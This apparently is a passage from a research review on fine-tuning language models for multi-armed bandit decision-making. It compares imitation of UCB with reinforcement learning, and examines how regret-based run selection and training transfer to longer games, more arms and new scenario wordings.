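Selecting training runs by regret can favor lucky runs, and this matters more in bandits than with full feedback. A run that picks one arm immediately and never switches has zero regret if that arm happens to be the best, while any run that checks the other arms has more. Training on the selected runs may therefore teach the model to commit early. This effect did not dominate, since suffix failures counted from early rounds fell after training in both open models, but the training games were short enough to favor runs that committed early and got lucky.

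The accompanying theorem shows that a single-layer network trained on the best runs learns to implement the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm, but only with full feedback and unlimited runs to choose from, so it does not settle the matter.

### Longer games, more arms and new wordings

*When Greedy Wins* is the only one of these studies to test how well imitation and several kinds of reinforcement learning transfer from the same training games. Models trained either way still had regret comparable to UCB's in games six times as long as the training games. For the model that imitated UCB's written calculations, errors in the scores jumped at round 51, the first round beyond its training. The effect on regret was small, probably because by then the arms' average rewards decide most choices.

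New types of reward caused more problems. When the imitation-trained model moved from rewards of 0 and 1 to normally distributed rewards, it miscalculated scores because it had not seen negative rewards in training, and it often did not use the results of its calculations. It had no such problems when moving from normally distributed rewards to rewards of 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching UCB transferred well in both directions. Models trained on the arms' rewards or on regret-based rewards were less reliable in their worst cases. The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation therefore depended on a training reward derived from UCB.

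Separate studies found that training carried over to problems with more arms. In BanditBench, imitation carried over from five arms to twenty. In a task with drifting rewards, training on low-regret runs carried over from three arms to five, and GPT-4o mini's highest regret fell from 454 to 419. Schmied and colleagues trained and tested their models on games of the same length, so they did not test whether training carries over to longer games.

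Park and colleagues tested new wordings most directly. GPT-4o mini wrote the training scenarios, on subjects such as health care, business and science fiction, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote new ones for the test. In a 50-round version of the drifting task, the highest regret on the new scenarios fell from 278 to 205. Nie and colleagues' tests also mix two wordings, because a model trained on choosing clothes also had to choose among videos with meaningless codes. No study compares imitation and reinforcement learning on the same new wordings.

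In Park and colleagues' training scenarios, the program drew the rewards independently of the text, and the instructions for writing the scenarios called for options with no obvious best choice. This prevents a model from guessing the answer from the description. It also teaches the model that descriptions carry no information about rewards, which is false in tasks such as sorting customers' questions. Testing the model on options with informative names before and after training would show whether it stops using those names.
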